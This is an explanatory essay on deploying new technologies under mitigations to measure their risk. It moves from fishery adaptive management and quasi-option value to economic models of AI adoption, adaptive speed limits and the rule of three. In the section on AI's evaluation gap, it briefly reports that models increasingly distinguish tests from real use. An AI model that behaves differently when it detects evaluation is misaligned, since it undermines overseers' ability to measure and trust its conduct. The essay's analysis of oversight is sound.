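# Deploying a New Technology Under Mitigations to Measure Its Risk, and Lifting the Mitigations as Evidence Accumulates

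## The argument and its background

Many new technologies may be dangerous to use, but nobody can measure the danger without using them. A fishery manager faces a similar problem when a fleet begins to work a stretch of ocean that nobody has fished before. The manager must decide how many boats to allow, but the catch is almost the only evidence about the fish, and too many boats could destroy the stock. Walters (1975), in *Adaptive Control Problems in Renewable Resource Development*, treated the fishery problem as a problem in control theory.

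One way to handle a new technology whose risk is unknown is to deploy it under strong mitigations, accept the unknown risk for a while, collect data from its use, and then lift whichever mitigations turn out to be unnecessary. People have reasoned this way, more or less explicitly, about fish stocks, laboratory biology, aircraft, drugs and lately AI systems. The argument has several parts and can fail at any of them.

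### Terms

The *hazard* of a technology is the harm it would cause at a given scale of use if nobody did anything to prevent it. (The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the word to any event or activity that could cause harm.) A *mitigation* is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, a limit on users, a human supervisor or a sealed laboratory. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place. *Exposure* is the amount of use the evidence comes from, measured in units such as miles, flights, patients or chatbot requests. For the fishery, the hazard is the damage unlimited fishing would do to the stock, the mitigation is a cap on boats, the residual risk is that the stock collapses despite the cap, and the exposure is the number of boats and the number of seasons they fish. In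 *staged deployment*, the manager raises the cap in steps and makes a new decision before each one.

The case for deploying a technology to learn about its risk applies only when the probability of failure is uncertain, because use teaches people nothing about a probability they already know. Suppose engineers know from long experience that machine A fails once in a thousand uses. Machine B is new, and it either never fails or fails once in a hundred uses. The engineers put the odds at nine to one that it never fails. On the first use, both machines have a one in a thousand chance of failing. After 300 uses without a failure, the chance that A fails on the next use is still one in a thousand, while the chance for B has dropped to roughly one in 18,000. A single failure would have raised the chance for B to one in a hundred.

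### The premises, and what would make them false

1. Analysis and laboratory tests cannot settle how large the risk is.
2. Deployment under mitigations yields data that can.
3. The mitigations keep the harm during the learning period bearable.
4. Somebody will collect the data, read it and act on it.
5. What people learn is worth the expected harm.

Therefore, deploy under mitigations. A further premise then governs what happens afterwards:

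6. Mitigations have costs, so those that the evidence shows to be unnecessary should go.

Premise 1 is false wherever people can quantify a technology's risk without deploying it. Nuclear engineers come fairly close to doing this. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies reactor risk by analysis, which it can do because it considers a limited set of failures, those that damage the core and release radioactivity. Risk can also be partly predictable. If a technology is new in some respects and thoroughly familiar in others, only part of its risk has to be measured through use.

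Data from use can also fail to show how risky the technology is, which would make premise 2 false. The harm may be too rare or too slow to appear in the exposure available, or the mitigations may keep the technology away from the conditions in which it is dangerous.

Premise 3 can be supported by a limit on how bad the harm would be, such as a trial with a hundred patients instead of a million, an organism that cannot survive outside the laboratory, or a switch that someone can use to shut the technology off. An estimate that harm is unlikely cannot support it, because the size of the risk is still unknown. The premise is false if the harm cannot be undone, if the release cannot be recalled, or if a mitigation stops less than its designers believe. It is also in tension with premise 2, because stronger mitigations make the harm easier to bear but make the data less informative about what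 would happen without them.

Somebody has to collect the data and act on it, and history suggests that this can't be taken for granted. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, describes the salmon hatcheries on North America's Pacific coast, where large-scale investment had run for more than 20 years before researchers varied the size of the young fish and their release date to see which combination survived best. The best combination was smaller fish released later than at most hatcheries. Sometimes the data arrives but nobody can act on it. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of environmental work at an international research institute in Austria, gives the example of the Santee River in the eastern United States, which engineers diverted into Charleston Harbor. The diversion failed to improve the flushing of silt and created a stagnant pool of salt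 water that raised dredging costs, but by then the project was generating electricity, and returning the river to its course had become politically impractical.

Premise 5 fails if the decision would be the same whatever the data showed, because the knowledge would then not improve the decision. It also fails if research would produce the same knowledge later with less harm, a comparison economists have modeled. It also matters who is harmed and who benefits, because a developer may find the tradeoff well worth making while bystanders bear the risk.

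Premise 6 has no force where a mitigation imposes almost no burden, and it is misleading where the evidence cannot distinguish an ineffective mitigation from one that prevents every incident. One safeguard against wishful readings of the evidence is a *lifting criterion*, a condition written down in advance that the evidence must meet before anyone weakens the mitigation.

### Where the argument comes from

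In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the underlying problem its usual name, the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. Designers could have altered it easily in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Everyone can see these effects now, but too much else depends on the car for anyone to change it quickly.

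Collingridge argued that people who choose a new technology decide under ignorance, unable to assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes. He therefore did not think better forecasting would help, and he recommended decisions that are *corrigible*, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage and are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip most of the remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. Deployment under mitigations is a remedy of this kind, because it is an attempt to learn about a technology's risks while the technology is still easy to change.

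Croy (1996) raises a good objection to this argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Corrigibility costs money, because someone has to pay for monitoring and for the capacity to reverse course, and must decide how much of each to buy. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have budgeted for measuring it. Croy concludes that the advice to keep technology corrigible is useless without some ability to predict, and that most technologies fortunately fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The same objection applies to deploying in order to learn. Whoever runs the deployment needs at least a rough idea of what the harm would look like, or the instruments will measure the wrong things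 and miss it.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky approached the question from the opposite side, as a critic of caution. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979 and prompted by the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) objected to a rule he summed up as "No trials without guarantees against error". He thought the steam engine would never have passed it. To prove that no harm will occur, he argued, analysts must rule out one hypothetical after another, at enormous expense, while the real faults of a first model appear only in use and get fixed in the second and third. He wrote that "Without error there is no learning", so a society that forbids the trials leaves its errors uncorrected.

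Wildavsky framed the choice as one between anticipation, which prevents evils before they occur, and resilience, the capacity to recover from them afterwards. He wanted a balance of the two, and conceded that he would guard in advance against the most likely and most dangerous evils. He also conceded that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply, because a varied supply lets people recover from a bad surprise in any one source. He did not explain in the letter which errors are too large to learn from. He also relied on competition to correct errors, and expected nuclear energy to lose out if it proved more dangerous at comparable cost. Competition works this way when buyers can see the danger and bear it themselves.

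Five years earlier, the ecologist Holling had described the limits of trial and error in *Notes Towards a Science of Ecological Management* (1974). He credited it with phenomenal increases in food and fibre, achieved with little understanding of ecosystems. It worked as long as a mistaken trial did minor damage and other trials remained possible. By the 1970s, he argued, the scale of human intervention could make one mistaken trial disastrous, yet people could not simply withhold action until they knew enough. Holling also pointed out that many ecosystems have several stable states. Such a system can absorb small disturbances and look much the same while the range of shocks it can absorb shrinks, until an ordinary fluctuation tips it into a different state. A long record without visible trouble can therefore occur even when the system is about to tip. He proposed moving from "fail-safe" design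 towards "safe-fail" design, which takes failure as inevitable and keeps its consequences tolerable.

*Adaptive management* grew from this. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee 1999) defines it as "implementing policies as experiments". Its founding texts are Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) and a 1986 book by Walters. Walters's leading example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Records from 1939 to 1973 showed the harvestable stock rising roughly in line with the number of adults that had spawned four years before, but they did not show whether still more spawners would produce still more fish. Walters drew two curves through the same points. In one, returns level off at a ceiling; in the other, they peak and then fall. Decades of careful fishing had produced data from the range where the two curves nearly agree. With a million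 spawners, the first predicts 4.4 million returning fish and the second 4.6 million, a difference too small to detect amid year-to-year noise of around 30%. With three million spawners, they predict 7.0 and 5.7 million.

Walters proposed letting more fish spawn to see what would happen. Some biologists strongly opposed this. They argued that fishermen would lose catch in the short term and might lose faith in the managers, and that more basic research might settle the question without disturbing anything. Walters took the concern about fishermen seriously, but he was not persuaded that research would be enough. Some of the relevant processes, such as disease outbreaks on crowded spawning grounds, do not appear in small local studies, so waiting for more research would lose harvest and leave the question unanswered.

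Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, later distinguished three ways of learning from management. Under plain trial and error, early choices are haphazard and managers keep what works. A *passive adaptive* manager fits the best single model to past data and acts as if it were true. This manager may never discover that the model is wrong, because a wrong model can predict the same results as the right one under the current policy. An *active adaptive* manager considers several models and chooses a policy partly because its results would help distinguish between them.

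Walters and Holling illustrate the choice with a small table of values. Keeping the present stock is worth 1.0 whichever theory holds. Raising it experimentally is worth 0.5 if the present stock is already best and 2.0 if a larger one is better. Weighted by probability, the experiment has the higher average value unless the manager is more than two-thirds sure that the present stock is best. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome will reject the experiment. Walters and Holling concede that decision theorists have no agreed rule for combining such numbers into public policy.

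Two of their other results bear on staged deployment. Experimenting on a single, unique system is often not worthwhile, but the balance changes drastically when there are many similar units, say ten lakes, because managers can try the new policy on a few. Their calculations also tended to favour either no experiment or a fairly bold one, since timid experiments have downsides and reveal little. Both results come from a setting where the usual consequence of error is a poor harvest. A trial among a few thousand users of a new technology resembles a trial on one lake in ten only if the harm stays with those users, and a bold experiment is much less attractive if the harm might spread beyond them.

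### Positions that resemble it

The case for release without mitigations keeps the first two premises, that the laboratory cannot settle the matter and that use can, but drops the one about bearable harm. In the AI debate it often appears as a claim about the burden of proof. Karnofsky notes that some people cite the immaturity of AI risk management as a reason to delay regulation while development continues unrestricted. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critical survey of such calls, cites an article by seventeen authors who held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. This standard requires evidence before restrictions are imposed, whereas the argument set out above starts with restrictions and requires evidence before they are lifted.

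Advocates of precaution who demand proof of safety first, an approach Wildavsky called "trial without error", accept that the risk is unknown and conclude that nobody should deploy the technology until the risk is known to be small. If premise 1 is true, this amounts to never deploying it, because the proof can come only from use. Defenders can reply that some possible harms justify never deploying a technology, and strong forms of the precautionary principle rest on this view. The main disagreement is over whether the mitigations cap the damage.

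Deploying a technology to measure its risk also differs from accepting a risk that has already been measured, though the two are easy to confuse because both end with people using something dangerous. A patient who takes a drug with a well-documented rate of side effects weighs a known harm against a known benefit, and that decision remains justified even if nobody records the outcome. The case for deploying to learn depends on monitoring the results and being willing to act on them, and if either is missing, the deployment is a gamble of unknown size.

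### The evidence dilemma in AI

For AI, the question usually arises as the "evidence dilemma", which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described in a scientific review that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Because AI advances quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, policymakers must often weigh benefits and risks without a large body of evidence. If they act early, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. This is recognisably Collingridge's dilemma, but with a technology that changes faster. Bengio and colleagues observe in the second edition that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

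The second edition also has the best evidence that premise 1 holds for AI, under the heading of an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the world. In one study it cites, language models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. Models have also become more prone to distinguish a test from real use, which weakens the laboratory evidence further. Karnofsky draws the uncomfortable conclusion for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons: firm numbers may be out of reach until systems that clearly pose the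 risk exist, and by then the risk may be significant. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI developer, and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.)

Several AI developers faced this choice in 2025. They tested new models, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its general practice of releasing successive systems and learning from each. The 2025 releases fit premises 1 and 3 well enough but fit premise 2 less well, because a safeguard that blocks dangerous questions about biology also keeps developers from gathering most of the evidence on what novices would have done with the answers.

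The first edition describes two kinds of risk framework then in development. Some impose specific mitigations when new evidence of risk appears; others require developers to supply evidence of safety before release. Deploying under mitigations and lifting them later differs from both, but it takes its early restrictions from the second, stricter kind and its reliance on new evidence from the first. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, marks a clear limit to this approach. Nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and much of the use happens where no one is monitoring, which casts serious doubt on premises 3 and 4.

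Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, even for models that stay on a company's own servers. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer holds the usage data and has commercial reasons to keep it private. Two policy documents address this problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence" on opportunities and risks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) urges policymakers to establish reporting infrastructure through which frontier developers would supply such evidence. Without measures like these, a developer can justify deployment as a way to learn, but outsiders cannot check what it learned.

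## When learning is worth the risk

People can learn a great deal from a deployment and still end up worse off. To judge whether the knowledge is worth the expected harm, as premise 5 requires, economists ask what people would do differently with that knowledge. The *value of information* is the expected gain from making a better decision later because of new evidence.

### A pilot in numbers

Suppose a new technology has a 10% probability of being harmful. Measuring benefits and harms in a common unit, full-scale use yields +10 if the technology is harmless and −200 if it is harmful. The expected value of immediate full release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Not releasing the technology is worth 0, so on this evidence nobody should release it.

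If someone could find out in advance, without any loss, whether the technology is harmful, they would release it only if it were harmless. The expected value would then be 0.9 × 10 = 9. Perfect information is therefore worth 9, and getting it is not worth an expected loss above 9.

A pilot under mitigations is one way to buy some of this information. Say it yields +0.5 if the technology is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, an expected −0.55. Taken alone the pilot loses, so the only reason to run it is what it might reveal. Let *d* be its detection probability, the chance that it reveals a serious hazard if there is one, and assume for now that it gives no false alarms. The developers scale up unless the pilot reveals harm. The whole plan is then worth the sum of three terms:

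- the pilot itself, −0.55
- the scale-up of a harmless technology, 0.9 × 10 = 9
- the scale-up of a harmful technology that the pilot missed, −200 × 0.1 × (1 − *d*) = −20(1 − *d*)

The total is 8.45 − 20(1 − *d*), which is positive only if *d* exceeds about 58%. With perfect detection the plan is worth 8.45, and with 80% detection it is worth 4.45.

Full release breaks even when the probability of harm is 4.8%. A clean result from a pilot with 80% detection lowers that probability from 10% to 2.2%, which is low enough to justify release. With 50% detection, a clean result lowers it only to 5.3%, so sensible developers would still not release, and they would have taken an expected loss of 0.55 for a result that could not change their decision. Running the weak pilot and treating a clean result as permission to release is worse, because that plan is worth −1.55. With detection between 55% and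 58%, a clean result would justify release, but the pilot is still not worth running because its expected harm outweighs the benefit of a better decision.

False alarms raise the required detection probability, *d*. If the pilot leads developers to reject a harmless technology 20% of the time, they lose a fifth of the expected 9, and the required *d* rises to about 67%. Whether the pilot is worth the risk depends on the actual *d*, which depends on how much evidence clean operation provides.

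Now let the pilot itself risk the full −200. Its expected value falls to 0.45 − 20 = −19.55. Even if it detects every harmful technology, the later scale-up adds only 9, so the plan is worth −10.55, hardly better than releasing at once. Detection no longer saves the pilot because the news arrives after the damage. With perfect detection, this pilot would be worth running only if its own loss in the harmful case stayed below 94.5, so the mitigations would have to remove more than half of the damage. With 80% detection they would have to remove nearly three quarters of it. (Whether anyone may impose such a pilot on other people is a separate, ethical matter.)

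In some systems, the only way to learn about a risk is to take it. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes a manager who draws down a natural resource that will collapse if it falls below an unknown threshold. While the resource stays above its historic minimum, the manager runs no risk of collapse but learns nothing about the threshold. Drawing it below that minimum either triggers the collapse or shows that the threshold is lower still. Even small steps below the minimum carry some risk.

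Companies face a milder version when they decide whether to adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying now, piloting and waiting. A pilot has a limited cost, and the company learns things about its own operations that it would not learn by waiting. It can still deploy later or give up. The management scholars Adner and Levinthal, whom the paper cites, cautioned that a sequence of decisions amounts to a real option only if the downside is bounded and there is a meaningful decision still to make. A pilot is therefore not a real option if it could be catastrophic or if its sponsors will scale up regardless of the results.

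### Waiting, and quasi-option value

So far the pilot has only needed to be better than doing nothing. If premise 1 is false, and research could settle the question without anyone using the technology, the pilot must also be better than research. Suppose a year of study would reveal for certain whether the technology is harmful, and the delay would reduce the later benefits by 5%. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, slightly more than the 8.45 from a perfect pilot. The pilot is better only if a year's delay would reduce the benefits by more than about 6%, even assuming the pilot takes no time.

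Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s, with forests and wild land in mind. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. In the same year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced what economists now call *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

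A small example, using the two-period model from Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), shows where quasi-option value comes from. A dam would permanently flood a valley. It earns 2 in the first period. In the second, there is a 70% chance that it is worth +10 and a 30% chance that the valley proves precious and the dam is worth −15, for an average of 2.5. A planner who considers only averages compares 4.5 for building now with 2.5 for building later, and builds now.

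But suppose the planner will know by the second period whether the valley is precious. A planner who waits can then build only if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 4.5 for building now. The quasi-option value is the amount by which the prospect of learning raises the value of leaving the valley alone, here 7 − 2.5 = 4.5. It equals the expected loss the planner avoids, 0.3 × 15. A planner who still decides by averages could correct the error by treating this amount as a tax on building now.

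An irreversible act can still be the best choice after counting quasi-option value. If the dam earned 5 in the first period, building at once would be worth 7.5 and would beat waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same rule for business investment, that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting. With the original dam, deferring costs 2 and the information is worth 4.5, so waiting is better. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if the valley is preserved (4.5), from the option value in the finance literature, which is the net advantage of preserving it (2.5).

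All of this assumes that the planner can learn while the valley is left undeveloped. This is *learning by waiting*, which comes with time and research while the scale of use stays fixed. Fisher and Hanemann call it independent learning. If the planner can learn only by building, which is *learning by doing*, a planner who waits learns nothing and the argument can reverse. Other economists had argued against Arrow and Fisher that learning by doing strengthens the case for at least some development, and Fisher and Hanemann accept the point.

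Fisher and Hanemann add two questions that anyone who invokes learning by doing should answer. The first is whether the information can come only from development. It probably can for oil off the California coast, since only exploratory wells will show whether the rock holds oil in commercial quantities. But biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions are usually like the plant example, in that the information can be obtained without development.

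Their other question is how much development is needed to learn about the risk. One economist had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If so, the best policy is a tiny trial rather than full development. If small trials reveal less, an intermediate scale may be best. In the pilot example, the question is how *d* changes with the size of the pilot. The models of AI adoption disagree mostly because they are built on different assumptions about this.

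### Two models of how fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back and will suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

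A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming, the rate at which it would arrive, the probability that the sector could not switch back, and the damage from being stuck with the technology. Sectors with little potential for damage therefore switch first. More dangerous ones follow as confidence grows, typically slowly at first and then faster.

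In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology get stuck with it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster progress slows the optimal rollout because potential damage grows along with capability, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only when damages exceed the sector's output; when they are smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

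In this model, learning does not depend on use. The formula for the 2.6% case implies that no sector adopts for roughly the first 18 years, yet society's estimate of the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption partly as a simplification and partly by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for weaknesses that researchers can find by testing, but much less so for effects on schools or labour markets. They also grant that early adoption may help people learn, which might justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that for future work.

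Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed this assumption. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses a scale of adoption between zero and full. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the scale, so adoption at half scale reveals it half the time. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more optimistic.

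Take a benefit of 1 per period and a damage of 10 if AI is harmful, and count the second period at 90% of the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 10%. Now let the planner learn by doing, and suppose adoption is reversible. A planner who puts the probability at 15% expects to lose 0.5 in the first period by adopting fully. But full adoption reveals the truth, and continuing only if AI is harmless is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The planner should accept the loss. The cutoff rises from 10% to about 17%; in general it is (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*D* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit, *D* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the payoffs it gives.)

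If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn leads an optimistic planner to adopt less at first and a pessimistic planner to adopt more. With the same payoffs, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 8% would adopt fully if learning were impossible, but should start at about 65% adoption if it can learn. A planner who puts the probability at 11% would adopt nothing without learning, but should start at about 44% with it.

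| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

The table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period adoption in Gans's model, compared with no learning. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution falls in the lower right cell. They therefore disagree with Gans largely about two factual questions, whether a laboratory can find the harm and whether people can back out after adopting the technology. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when the process under study is the same outside the laboratory, as with many drugs and building materials, and badly when AI changes how people behave. For example, a laboratory study would measure only generative AI's direct effect on students,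 although the technology might demotivate them at first by making assessment harder and give them personalised teaching over the longer term.

Gans's result supports a small pilot only if the pilot reveals far more than its share of the danger. The pilot described earlier has one-twentieth of the payoffs of full release. If detection rose in proportion to scale, it would reveal a harmful technology 5% of the time, well short of the 58% it needs. That is why the best choice in his reversible case is either full adoption or none. A small pilot can reveal enough when the harm is a common side effect that affects patients one at a time, but is unlikely to when the harm appears only once most people use the technology.

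Gans finds that when people learn by doing and can reverse adoption, measures that reduce the damage substitute for learning, because they leave less harm to avert by learning. In the pilot example, suppose a mitigation that can stay in place at full scale cuts the loss from 200 to 50. Full release is then worth 9 − 5 = +4 without any pilot, and the value of perfect information drops from 9 to 5.

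Neither model offers much support for letting a developer decide alone. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and that sectors sometimes adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, could profit from disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the less dangerous sectors choose freely while barring the most dangerous ones until a set date, which is staged deployment by sector. Gans considers a single planner, but notes that countries can learn from one another's adoption. This usually leads to too little experimentation, because each country would like the others to go first.

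### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses the scale of a technology in each period and can never reduce it. Evidence grows with scale and with time, and what is learned from one can depend on the other. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used a product and several years have passed. The firm sees everything the regulator sees, and possibly more. It also cares less about harm than the regulator does, or keeps a larger share of the gains, so it wants to take more risk than the regulator would like.

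They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that changes as evidence accumulates. The regulator would set the cap as follows.

1. It imagines that it runs the technology itself and has only its own evidence to go on.
2. For each period, and for everything it might have learned by then, it works out the scale it would choose. Holding back has a value here, because a technology that is still small can stay small if bad news arrives.
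3. It announces that scale as a hard cap. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.
4. As evidence comes in, the cap follows the plan. Reassuring evidence lets it rise, and bad evidence holds it where it is.

The cap is *robust*, meaning that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits guarantees the regulator a better result in the worst case. The worst case covers whatever the firm might privately know and any degree of extra appetite for risk that the model allows. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no scheme can beat direct control by the regulator, so no scheme can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap always delivers at least this much. If the firm grows right up to the cap, the outcome matches direct control. If it stays below the cap, it has held back despite liking risk more than the regulator does, so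 its private evidence must be worrying enough that the regulator, on average, gains from the restraint.

In the pilot example, full release breaks even for society at a 4.8% probability of harm. A firm that bears only half of the loss of 200 breaks even at 9.1%. If the firm's private tests put the probability at 12%, it holds back, as the regulator would want. If they put it at 7%, the firm wants to scale up, but a regulator who saw the same tests would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this *weak optimism* in *Robust Technology Regulation*, which uses a simpler model with learning by doing only. They show that without a hard limit, weak optimism can leave the regulator with unboundedly bad results. For instance, under a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst case is a long run without disasters that keeps the firm just optimistic enough to continue. A hard cap prevents this,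 but it also stops a firm whose private evidence rightly shows that the technology is safe.

A policy is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has good reason to abandon it partway. This means that, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Policies can fail this test in several ways. A firm that expects the regulator to change its mind may speed up or hold back to influence the change. The regulator may learn enough about the firm to rule out the dangers that justified the original rule. Or the technology may have grown so far that enforcing the rule no longer serves the regulator's purpose. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that is also time-consistent. Intuitively, the cap at each date is the scale the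 regulator would choose at that date anyway, so firms can believe that the regulator will relax the cap after good evidence and hold it after bad evidence.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a regulator with good reason to trust a firm might do better on average with looser rules. The regulator also needs a starting probability of harm, an estimate of how bad the harm would be, and a way to measure scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them.

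The most important assumption is that scale can only rise. This fits knowledge well, since people who have learned to build a bomb do not forget how, but it fits many products poorly, because a company can withdraw a drug or switch off an online service. If people can recall a technology, a regulator could lower the cap as well as hold it, so restraint now would be much less valuable as protection against later bad news. This strengthens the argument for a larger and earlier trial, as in Gans's reversible case. The proofs for the speed limit do not cover technologies that can be recalled, so the same cap may not be the best policy for them.

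The value of a recall depends on how quickly it works. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, the expected loss disappears if sectors can always switch back, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, however likely a disaster is. This conclusion depends on the assumption that sectors able to switch back do so instantly and suffer no damage. In the earlier example, the full release was worth −11. If a recall stops the harm after a tenth of the 200 in damage, the release is worth 9 − 2 = +7. If it takes effect only after half of the damage, the release is worth −1. A recall can also come too late, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models, which might be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it became clear that they harm learning.

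Waiting can reveal a risk and also give people time to reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a harmful technology that may become safe as people develop protections, and find that the speed limit still holds, with a different cap. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when this extra time is worth having. The same question underlies proposals to pace AI, such as that of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Gan models an AI laboratory over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and illustrate the tradeoff rather than measure it.

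In this scenario, a month of safety research at the usual effort removes about 8% of all later risk. A month's pause also adds a month of exposure to the existing system. At the start that system is barely dangerous, so a pause clearly lowers the total risk. After about month 16, a pause at the usual research effort raises the total risk, because the current system is already very dangerous and little of the period remains in which new knowledge can help. Starting later can still be better if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to about month nine. The later start is only modestly better, cutting the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

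Gan's results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research is as productive as the value fitted to the forecasters' judgments, a regulator could keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling and still limit the delay to one year. If its true productivity is below about 57% of that value, no policy can meet both limits.

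## What a record without accidents proves

The pilot in the earlier example was worth running only if it had at least about a 58% chance of revealing a harmful technology. That chance depends on how often the harm occurs and how many uses the pilot includes. If each use causes a visible accident with probability *r*, independently of the others, then the probability that no accident occurs in *n* uses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the probability of detecting the harm is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses on average, a pilot needs about 8,600 uses to reach a 58% chance of detection and about 16,100 to reach 80%.

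### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper limit on *r* after a clean record. Suppose *n* trials have passed without an accident. The limit is the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* clean trials, the accident rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes ten times as many. If one accident happens along the way, the 3 becomes 4.7. (All this assumes that someone fixes *n* in advance. Looking at the data repeatedly and stopping when they look good weakens the guarantee.)

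The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record. The probability that the rate is below the limit may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what people believed beforehand. For machine B's 300 clean uses, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 100. The engineers could reach a far lower figure because they had ruled out every failure rate except zero and 1 in 100 before they began.

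### Self-driving cars

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that they are no worse. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving at 25 miles an hour, day and night, for 12.5 years. If some deaths do occur, showing that the cars have a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

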